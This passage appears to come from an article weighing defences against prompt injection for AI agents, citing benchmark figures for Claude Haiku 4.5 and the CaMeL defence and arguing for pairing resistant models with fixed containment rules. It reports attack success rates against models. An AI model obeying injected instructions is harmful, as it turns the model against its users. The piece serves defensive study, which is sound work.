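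The opposing view is that models are becoming resistant enough to attacks for ordinary work, and containment has too many drawbacks to be the default. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode is "not necessary for most users". The best support for this view in *AutoDojo* comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. With no added defence, it completed 70.2% of its tasks, and the adaptive attacker succeeded in about 2% of cases. The CaMeL defence had only slightly lower attack success rates and completed far fewer tasks.

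But that attacker had only six rounds, and in Anthropic's own tests a better-trained attacker was far more successful against the same models. Companies can combine the two approaches by running a resistant model under fixed rules. The rules limit what a successful injection can do, and the model's resistance helps protect the answers from false information that the rules don't block.
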